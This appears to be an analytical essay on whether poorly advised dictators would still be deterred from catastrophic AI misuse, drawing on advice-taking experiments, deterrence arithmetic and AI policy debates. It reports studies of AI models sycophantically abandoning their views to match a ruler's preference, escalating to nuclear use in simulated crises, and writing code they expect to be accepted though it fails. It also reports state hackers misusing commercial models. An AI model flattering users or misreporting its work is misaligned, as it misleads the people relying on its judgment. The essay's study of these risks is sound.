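| 208 people about to start a business degree, most still in full-time work | They rated their own power at work | Colleagues rated the more powerful ones as slightly less open to advice |
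| 63 undergraduates estimating university fees | They rated their own power over others | Those who felt more powerful gave advice less weight (a correlation of −0.33) |
| 254 adults estimating the value of coins in jars | They wrote about a time when they had power or lacked it | Weights of 0.19 with power and 0.28 without |
| 126 students estimating university fees | The same writing task | Weights of 0.19 with power and 0.25 without |

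In all four studies, people with more power were also more confident in their own judgment. In the two experiments, their first answers were no more accurate than anyone else's, so the extra confidence had no basis.

The evidence that power made their final answers worse is weaker. In the last experiment, the students who had written about having power were off by an average of $10,015, compared with $8,748 for the others, but a gap that large could fairly easily arise by chance (p = 0.086). However, they lost significantly more accuracy than the others by not averaging their own guess with the adviser's.

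Independent researchers have often failed to replicate priming experiments, in which a brief task or cue is supposed to change how people behave. The workplace survey avoids this problem, but the effect it found was small and became statistically significant only after See and colleagues controlled for other factors, such as how good a leader each person seemed.

Even if the effect is real, it would change few decisions about catastrophic risks. In the first worked example about deterrence, the leader holds back if he puts the chance of punishment above 0.10. Suppose he starts at 0.05 and an adviser correctly tells him that it is 0.56. If he gives the advice a weight of 0.28, his estimate rises to 0.19. If he gives it a weight of 0.19, his estimate rises to 0.15, which is still enough to hold him back. The danger is a ruler who ignores advice entirely or never hears the correct estimate.

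### Students, officials and dictators

Students may be adequate substitutes for officials in experiments. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Joshua Kertzer compared experiments run on both political elites and ordinary people, and found that the two groups usually responded in similar ways.

Officials sometimes take part in simulated crises too. Reid Pauly studied American war games from the Cold War and found that the officials and officers who played them were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. This is useful evidence about how experienced people think about nuclear war, but the players were Americans in a game, and they didn't risk being killed for contradicting the player in charge.

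A dictator's court differs from all these settings in ways that probably make its advice worse. The punishments are far heavier, the ruler has usually spent years removing people who disagreed with him, and those who remain have learned what he likes to hear. But a ruler also has a stronger reason to listen than a student with almost nothing at stake in judging a jar of coins, because misjudging an enemy may get him killed. The experiments support the direction of the effects, but we can't use the effect sizes to estimate how badly informed any particular ruler is.

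### What an AI adviser could add

An AI model has no job or family to lose, so a ruler cannot frighten it as Stalin frightened Golikov. It can also read far more than any official, including sources that officials would rather hide. A model with access to the Moscow press in February 2022 could have shown Putin the retired colonel's article predicting that Ukrainians would fight. One with good maps and photographs of Cuba might have shown Khrushchev that the island's palm trees would not hide his missiles.

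But an AI adviser would still depend on people to decide what it may read, and often to type the ruler's question and bring back the answer. If Saddam had asked a model about his seventy broken-down vehicles, it would have relied on the same false reports that he did. AI is therefore more promising for judging foreign governments, about which there is plenty of outside information, than for judging the ruler's own army.

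In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) made an early and influential case for the opposite view, that AI could worsen dictators' judgment. They argued that it may reinforce a regime's ideology and fantasies at the expense of an accurate picture of the world. Democracies have biased algorithms too, but the people they harm can protest. In an autocracy the bias is harder to see, especially for its leaders.

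The essay appeared shortly before ChatGPT, and its argument was mostly about systems that monitor and predict what citizens do. A newer worry is that a ruler will ask a chatbot for advice and it will agree with him.

### How often models flatter their users

AI models are sycophantic partly because developers train them to give the answers people prefer, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Kwik (2025), in *Digital Yes‐Men*, applies this concern to the models that armed forces use to choose targets and plan operations. A model might assess a plan favourably because the commander favours it. Kwik argues that better design can never remove the problem entirely, so armed forces also need to train the people who use these systems. The article is theoretical and does not measure how often military systems flatter their users.

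Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, measured flattery in 17 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash. They asked each model whether something was good or bad, covering 600 everyday topics such as diet and personal finance, and repeated each question 30 times. If at least 80% of the answers to a question agreed, they counted the shared answer as the model's firm view. They then started new conversations in which the user preferred the opposite view but gave no reasons.

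The models abandoned their firm view in 5% to 56% of cases. The eight closed models, from OpenAI and Google, did so in at most 17.5% of cases, and more capable models generally did better. Small open models, which anyone can download and modify, did worst.

These rates affect how much a ruler can learn from a model's approval. Suppose a model's own judgment is equally likely to favour or oppose an attack, and the ruler says he wants one. If the model switches to his side in 5% of the cases where its own judgment opposes the attack, its approval reflects its own judgment 95% of the time. If it switches in 56% of those cases, the figure falls to 64%. A ruler could avoid the problem by not telling the model what he wants, but a model with access to his speeches may already be able to infer it.

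Jiang and colleagues also tried to train software to spot these reversals from the answer alone. Their best general detector averaged 70%, where guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. A ruler would therefore probably find it hard to tell when a model was flattering him.

But questions about diet have no right answer, and advice can reasonably take account of what someone likes. A model may be less likely to tailor its answer to the user on a question of fact, such as the number of tanks in Ukraine. The models tailored their answers least on the environment and health, which also suggests that they do so less where standards are widely shared.

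Other research bears on whether a ruler's rank would make models more deferential. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) discusses an earlier finding that users' claims of expertise changed sycophancy rates by 4.4% at most. It argues that recognised rank matters more than claimed skill, and reports that models deferred more to a qualified physician than to a first-year medical student. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) found that five models accepted a false claim more often when several authorities supported it than when one did. This could be a serious problem in a dictatorship, where ministers, generals and newspapers may all repeat the ruler's opinion in the documents a model reads.

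The tone of a request may also matter. *SWAY* (2026) scored models on how much a user's wording swayed their judgments of personal disputes. Anthropic's Claude models were much less sycophantic than the Llama and Mistral models in most conditions. But when users phrased their view as an instruction, Claude Opus's score rose from 0.14 with the most tentative wording to 0.51 with the firmest.

A regime could probably also make a model more agreeable on purpose, since training for warmth can do this by accident. Lujain Ibrahim and others, cited by Jiang and colleagues, trained models to be warmer and found that this made them more sycophantic and less reliable. Since 2023 China has required generative AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values". That rule does not cover a private system for the leadership, and a sensible ruler might want a franker model for himself than for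 his subjects. But his officials would have to build it, and they might be afraid to give him one that criticised his plans.

### Repression and the data AI learns from

In Wintrobe's dilemma, fear hides what people think. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls the AI version the "digital dictator's dilemma". According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), Yang used an experiment with AI and data on Chinese censorship to show that the more a government had already censored and repressed people, the less accurate its AI was at censorship.

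The Carnegie Endowment explains that people who expect punishment avoid sensitive subjects or write about them in puns, euphemisms and words that sound alike. This leaves the AI with few clear examples of dissent, and those examples keep changing.

More data of the same kind hardly improves accuracy, according to a discussion of Yang's results in Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023). Adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, where Chinese censors could not delete them, improved accuracy a great deal. A dictatorship can therefore partly escape the dilemma by learning from freer societies. Yang and Margaret Roberts warn in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that censorship and propaganda can also shape AI built in democracies.

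Yang measured how well AI recognises posts that a censor would delete. Applying the result to advice about war is an extrapolation, and probably a weak one for foreign threats, because most of the evidence about what the United States would do in a crisis does not come from frightened Chinese citizens. The dilemma applies more directly to questions such as whether soldiers would obey an order or whether the public would support a war.

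### Language models in simulated crises

Even an honest and well-informed model could give dangerous advice if it misjudged how threats work. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises a test in which older models ran fictional countries during a 14-day crisis. All of them escalated, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it would do and then secretly chose what to do, so it could bluff. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

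Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level moves, which ranged from alerts to actual strikes. The models could choose from eight kinds of concession, from a minor one to complete surrender, but never chose any.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one, often when it was about to lose. This resembles a gambler taking bigger risks when facing a loss. Payne cautions that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not fully explain the difference.

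The models could also identify a danger and still dismiss it. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but then predicted another empty threat and lost to a nuclear attack. Stalin made a similar mistake in June 1941, despite many warnings.

These results apply more to compellence than deterrence, because the games began with a crisis already under way. The models also played leaders rather than advisers, in contests that one side had to win, and had no lives or countries to lose. Their refusal to concede may reflect this setup as much as any lasting tendency. However, Payne reports that when Max Lamparth and colleagues gave national-security experts and older models a fictional crisis between the United States and China, the models were significantly more aggressive.

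Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, came closer to testing advice. They asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, about half of them on nuclear escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. The share of answers recommending nuclear threats ranged from 8% to 22% across the models.

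The advice also depended on which country received it. In otherwise identical situations, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. All eight models except Claude did so most often for North Korea. Different advice may be justified, since countries' forces and policies differ. But Kim Jong Un might receive more aggressive advice than an American president would, partly because the model predicts that North Korea will behave aggressively.

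Telling the models that the country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible had a smaller effect. It raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by four to eight percentage points in three models and made no significant difference in the others. If the same holds outside the test, a ruler who wrongly believes he is about to fall, and tells the model so, would get only slightly more aggressive advice.

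The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of those prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Officials who fear the ruler could therefore distort a model's advice without changing the model, by asking repeatedly and passing on only the answers they choose. If a model supports a nuclear threat one time in five, for example, an official who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one answer in favour.

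### AI in real governments

At least one autocracy has announced plans to use AI at the highest level of government. In June 2025 Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, said an AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. The Emirates is a federation of monarchies whose ruling families share power, so it is not a clear case of personalist rule. It is also unclear from the announcement what the system advises on or whether ministers listen to it.

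Armed forces in democracies are adopting similar tools. The Dutch army, for example, is developing its own chatbot, DefGPT, according to the Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* (2025). Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia and China but not North Korea or Israel, have said that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A leader could keep that promise and still ask a model whether the enemy is bluffing.

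The experiments on people measure how they conceal information and neglect advice when little is at stake, and the tests of AI measure how models answer invented questions. We can still only guess whether a ruler would judge a threat better with an AI adviser than without one. A closer test would be a simulated crisis in which some leaders have an AI model as well as human aides, and others have only the aides. Leaders could punish their aides, and the aides would decide what the model reads. A leader could still reject an accurate warning from a model as easily as Stalin rejected the one from Berlin.

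## Whether the deterrence argument holds for AI misuse

Bad advice increases the danger of AI misuse only if it leads a ruler to order something he would otherwise have been too afraid to order. The argument that fear will hold him back has three premises:

1. The ruler wants to survive and stay in power.
2. Catastrophic misuse of AI would probably endanger him. If he ordered an AI-assisted biological attack or a crippling cyberattack, the victim would trace it and retaliate, or the damage would spread to his own country.
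3. He knows this.

If all three are true, he should refrain.

Deterrence assumes that an AI attack would endanger the dictator, that he knows this, and that he cares about his life. Frightened or flattering officials can weaken only the second assumption. But the other two can fail even when he is well informed. A dying ruler may have little to lose, and one set on conquest or revenge may value that goal above his own survival. An attack may also be fairly safe for him if it is hard to trace or the victim is too afraid of a wider war to retaliate.

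Even if all the premises are true, a ruler may still attack if he expects to lose power anyway, as Saddam Hussein did before he invaded Kuwait. The argument also assumes that the ruler makes the decision.

### Believing that nobody can trace the attack

Khrushchev relied on a marshal's assurance that palm trees would hide his missiles in Cuba. A ruler planning a secret attack with AI would depend on similar assurances from hackers or biologists who wanted his approval, and he could not easily check them.

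Sometimes the assurances might be true. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney) points out that AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods to make the evidence point to the wrong government. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that attacks that are hard to trace will tempt attackers. Biological attacks can be difficult to trace even without AI. The FBI took almost seven years to conclude that an American army scientist had posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

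Suppose, as in the first worked example, that a ruler would gain 10 from an attack and lose 100 if the victim retaliated. He thinks there is a 90% chance of retaliation if the victim finds out who was responsible. If the weapon is a disease that might reach his own country, he expects to lose another 50 that way.

| What the ruler believes | Expected loss | Gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% chance of being traced | 63 | 10 | Refrains |
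| 10% chance of being traced | 9 | 10 | Acts |
| 10% chance of being traced, 20% chance that the disease reaches his country | 19 | 10 | Refrains |
| 10% chance of being traced, 1% chance that the disease reaches his country | 9.5 | 10 | Acts |

A much larger punishment would help. If he stood to lose 1,000 from retaliation, even a 10% chance of being traced would mean an expected loss of 90. But governments are reluctant to destroy a country on doubtful evidence, so an attack that is hard to trace is also less likely to bring the most severe response.

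A ruler who underestimates the chance of punishment is more likely to be deterred from an open attack than from one he thinks he can deny. Deniability lowers the true chance of punishment, so a smaller misjudgment is enough to make the attack seem worth the risk.

Karl Mueller gives one reason for optimism in his contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Attacks small or subtle enough to hide may also do limited damage. A catastrophe would bring an enormous investigation, which could use intercepted messages and defectors as well as laboratory evidence. The ruler would have to trust everyone involved to stay silent for years.

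### Misjudging where retaliation begins

Stalin misjudged the American response in Korea, and Russian officials misjudged Western sanctions in 2022, partly because the responding governments had not yet decided what to do.

The same problem would be worse with AI, because no government has yet had to respond to a catastrophic AI attack. Precedents from other cyberattacks may also mislead a ruler. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malware aimed at Ukraine that spread around the world and did roughly $10 billion of damage. The American and British governments took eight months to blame Russia publicly. The United States then imposed sanctions and, in 2020, charged six Russian officers. A ruler could conclude that large cyberattacks bring only light penalties, and not notice that his own were approaching the scale at which the victim would respond with force.

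Mueller expects that attacks below some threshold will have little chance of provoking nuclear retaliation, but that nobody will know exactly where the threshold is. Announcing a red line would remove some of this uncertainty, but an attacker would also learn how far he could safely go.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a vague threat can be enough to deter. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the threat works, since nobody knows how often a rival was tempted to try.

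A ruler would have to be badly deluded to think that a victim would tolerate an attack that killed millions. A much smaller misjudgment could lead him to launch a cyberattack, because cyberattacks range from minor to severe. A ruler who has gone unpunished for causing a one-hour blackout may try one that lasts a day, and then a week. North Korea's leaders may have learned a similar lesson from the weak responses to their seizure of the *Pueblo* and sinking of the *Cheonan*.

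### Trusting a weapon that does not work as promised

When Saddam's weapons developers promised him devices they could not build, he could at least have demanded a demonstration. But biologists cannot safely test how a new disease would spread through a population, and hackers cannot rehearse an attack on an enemy's real nuclear command system. A new kind of weapon also has no track record against which a leader could check an official's exaggerated claims.

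AI could add errors of its own. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI who contributed to the same collection as Mueller, notes that AI systems sometimes write code that they expect people to accept even though it doesn't solve the problem. An official could pass such a result to the ruler in good faith.

The most dangerous false assurance about a biological weapon would be that it could not harm the ruler's own people. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, lists the risk of such harm among the obstacles to using biological weapons, along with fear of retaliation and arms control. Fearon suspects that a pathogen that targets only one population would be hard to develop, because people vary genetically and immune systems are complex. But an official who wanted to please the ruler could claim to have developed one anyway. In the last row of the table, that claim is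 enough to make the ruler attack.

Malware can escape too. NotPetya reached Russian companies, including the state oil firm Rosneft.

On the other hand, a ruler does not need good advisers to know that diseases spread. North Korea closed its borders in January 2020, earlier than most countries, and kept them almost entirely shut for more than three years. Kim Jong Un was evidently afraid of an epidemic, even though he may know little about virology.

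Officials might also tell a ruler that AI could find and disable an enemy's nuclear weapons before they could be fired. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much he would have to value victory before such a strike looked worthwhile:

*V\* = [I + (1 − π) × D] / π*

Here π is the chance that the strike prevents retaliation, D is the damage he suffers if it does not, and I is the cost of mounting the attack. Suppose that I is 10 and D is 1,000.

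| Believed chance that the strike prevents retaliation | Value of victory needed to justify it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9,100 |
| 50% | 1,020 |
| 90% | 122 |

A ruler who valued victory at 500 would strike if he put the chance of success above 67%. If the true chance was 10%, he would have to overestimate it by more than 57 percentage points, which is a fairly wide margin. But he could make an error that large if all his experts depended on the same programme for their careers.

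Fearon doubts that AI will ever make such a strike reliable against a well-prepared nuclear power, which can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep important systems off any network. If he is right, the danger comes mainly from rulers who believe otherwise. It can also come from their opponents, because a government that expects to lose its deterrent may attack first.

Khrushchev could ship his missiles home, but nobody can recall a pathogen after releasing it.

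### Not knowing what subordinates are doing

Khrushchev did not authorise the shooting down of an American plane over Cuba in 1962, and Putin may not have known about the parcels that caught fire in 2024.

AI could make unauthorised operations easier by reducing the number of people needed. Brundage argues that a capable model could replace many of the experts and much of the expensive research that a sophisticated attack once required. He is mainly concerned with terrorists and criminals, but a small unit inside a security service could benefit in the same way, and it would start with more money and protection.

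The deterrence condition fits such a case poorly because the person who acts is not the person the victim is trying to frighten. An officer might expect a promotion if the operation succeeds and the ruler's protection if it fails. Coup-proofing makes supervision harder, since agencies the ruler has set against one another have reasons to hide their work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a related point about deterrence between AI powers, warning that there is always "someone who doesn't get the word", an expression Kennedy used when an American plane strayed into Soviet airspace during the Cuban missile crisis.

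Fear of retaliation can still help by making a ruler supervise his subordinates more closely. Saddam controlled his chemical warheads much more closely than he controlled the burning of Kuwait's oil wells. A ruler would probably guard a biological weapon at least as carefully as those warheads. He is less likely to keep track of an AI model that his hackers use every day, and deterrence could fail if he misses even one of their operations.

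### Accidents

Deterrence works by influencing decisions, so it does little to prevent accidents. The Soviet Union avoided nuclear war for decades but still had the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), simple safety measures failed, the authorities' response made the failures worse, and the reactor released 400 times as much radiation as the Hiroshima bomb.

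Fear and secrecy affect accidents more directly than they affect deterrence. An official who hides an accident gives the damage time to spread, even if the ruler would have stopped it at once. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), by Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers, applies this concern to China. It concludes that AI catastrophes are especially likely to start there because the government is hurrying AI development, has mismanaged past crises and censors news of accidents. The censorship argument is persuasive, but its evidence comes largely from other fields, such as industrial safety and the handling of COVID-19. The argument also does not show that Russia, Iran or North Korea poses the same risk, since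 their AI industries are much smaller.

Democracies have a version of the problem too. A free press makes accidents harder to hide, but it does not remove the pressure to hurry. Brundage's examples of companies cutting corners come mostly from the United States. In 2025, outside experts typically had a few days to a few weeks to test a new model, while two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also each said they might relax their safeguards if competitors did.

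### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A government might also fear that a rival will develop AI powerful enough to dominate everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will respond by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could start with covert interference, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing data centres.

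This deterrence is meant for rational governments with advanced AI. Against terrorists and other rogue actors, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on denying them dangerous capabilities by controlling advanced chips, protecting models from theft and building safeguards against misuse into the models.

Critics doubt that governments could agree on what would trigger the sabotage. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the red line, which must be impossible to avoid crossing on the way to the forbidden act, possible to monitor, and clear to both sides. The other four are that the threatening state is able to act, that it is willing to act, that the threatened harm outweighs the gain from the forbidden act, and that the target responds to incentives.

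Abecassis considers the red lines the weakest part of the proposal. Hendrycks has suggested drawing one at fully automated AI research, in which large numbers of AI systems develop their successors. But AI's share of research grows gradually, so a rival may never see an obvious moment to act. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether red lines could work. One observed that making a line more concrete ties it less closely to the danger it is meant to prevent.

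Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would do enough damage. The Stuxnet worm, which attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If sabotage only delays a project, a government that expects to gain world dominance may accept the delay.

Another objection is that governments could misread each other's progress. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistaking this for a race to superintelligence. Governments could also underestimate a rival's progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that needed much less computing power than they expected.

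Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. Talks, inspections and gradual escalation would give each side chances to correct its mistakes. They expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that MAIM does not need attribution, because a government that fears sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it could never prove who did it.

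Sabotage can stop a badly informed ruler's AI project even if nobody has told him about the threat. But if he already fears overthrow, he could mistake an attack on a data centre for the start of a war to remove him.

Under MAIM, each government must also judge when its rival has become dangerous. A ruler would judge this poorly if his officials looked for alarming signs because he expected them, as the KGB's stations did in the 1980s. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves write that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' best models. A ruler in that position would be gambling because he saw no better option.

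Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster race would make such mistakes more likely. Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the long one before very capable AI arrives, when governments can only guess at one another's abilities and intentions. Quicker and more open progress would shorten that period, and advanced AI could then help leaders predict how an opponent would react. Brundage expects speed to cause crises because AI could change the balance of power within weeks or months, whereas Cold War governments had years to develop hotlines and a shared understanding of deterrence.

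Brundage's argument applies more readily to personalist rulers. Kreps concedes that authoritarian governments may prefer secrecy, and a ruler who rejects human advice may reject an AI forecast too. Bad news also reaches a leader more slowly when officials fear delivering it, so a faster race would leave him with more outdated information.

### What Russia, Iran and North Korea do with AI

AI companies have reported much less dramatic misuse by these governments. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had stopped a group linked to Russia from using its model Claude in a hacking campaign against more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defence organisations. Martin (2026) reports in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the activity matched that of Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western agencies attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.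 The hackers broke into hotel Wi-Fi providers and redirected travellers to computers they controlled.

Iran and North Korea have used AI to prepare cyberattacks. The Iranian group APT42 used it to search for official email addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. The North Korean group UNC2970 used Google's Gemini to gather intelligence on its targets, according to Security Affairs' *Google: state-backed hackers exploit Gemini AI for cyber recon and attacks*.

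These operations are becoming more ambitious. In a report on late 2025, Google said it had not yet seen state hackers gain abilities that fundamentally changed the threat, according to Frontier Enterprise's *Chinese, Iranian hackers keep using AI to boost activities, says Google*. By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing a move towards using AI on an industrial scale. In September, Townsend's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) reported that criminals and state-sponsored hackers were increasingly automating their attacks. In November, the Google Threat Intelligence Group said that attacks using AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves, had crossed "a significant threshold".

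No government is publicly known to have carried out a catastrophic attack with AI, but the tools are so new that this restraint proves little. The spying fits an older pattern in which Russia and North Korea take risks with operations they can deny. It is weak evidence about whether their rulers would order mass killing, and it is unclear how much the rulers know about each operation.

Anthropic's report shows that using a foreign company's AI can leave evidence, but a government can avoid that risk by running a downloaded model on its own computers.

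### Measures that rely less on the ruler's judgment

A government can privately tell a ruler in plain terms which act will bring which response, without forcing him to back down in public. William Burns delivered such warnings to Russia in 2021 and 2022. But in 1991 Tariq Aziz refused to take Bush's letter to Saddam, so it is safer to send the same message through several people. A ruler who thinks he can hide an attack may also need proof, such as details of an earlier operation he believed was secret. Giving him that proof could reveal how investigators traced the operation and help his hackers avoid the same mistake, but it would correct his belief that he can escape detection, which is the error that weakens deterrence most.

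**Messages to subordinates.** On 17 March 2003 President George W. Bush told Iraqi soldiers and officials not to obey any order to use weapons of mass destruction, and said that following orders would be no defence. Iraq had no such weapons left, so the warning was never tested. Similar messages could discourage scientists and hackers from taking part in an attack, including one that the ruler had not approved. However, disobedience can be fatal in a personalist regime, and a ruler who hears foreigners appealing to his officers may conclude that a coup is coming. It would therefore be better to limit the message to specific acts and avoid calling for the ruler's removal.

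**Assurances.** A ruler also needs to believe that he will be safer if he refrains from misusing AI. Mueller writes that rewards work best when they continue as long as the other side behaves well, because both sides then have something to lose by breaking the agreement. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and assurance between the United States and China as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba helped Khrushchev retreat in 1962. The United States would find it harder to reassure Kim Jong Un after capturing Venezuela's president in January 2026. It could still tell him that it would not attack over ordinary AI development, though he might not believe it.

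**Denial of capability.** Controls on chips and models can keep some attackers from acquiring dangerous abilities, while vaccines, backup power systems and better cyber defences limit what an attack can achieve. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry resilient enough that attacking it would accomplish little. In the example of the hidden attack, the ruler expected to gain 10 and lose 9. If he thought the attack had only an even chance of working, his expected gain would fall to 5, below his expected loss, and he would refrain. If nobody told him about the defences, he might attack anyway, but he would fail half the time.

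Denial also offers some protection against accidents and disobedient officers, which threats against a ruler do not. But defenders must pay for it before any attack, and an attacker can look for whatever remains undefended. Mueller adds that even a small chance of success may tempt someone if the attack is cheap, as many cyberattacks are. Controls on AI models are weakest once anyone can download a capable model, because its developer cannot take back the copies. That makes it more important to control the materials and equipment that a biological attack would still require, and to detect outbreaks early.
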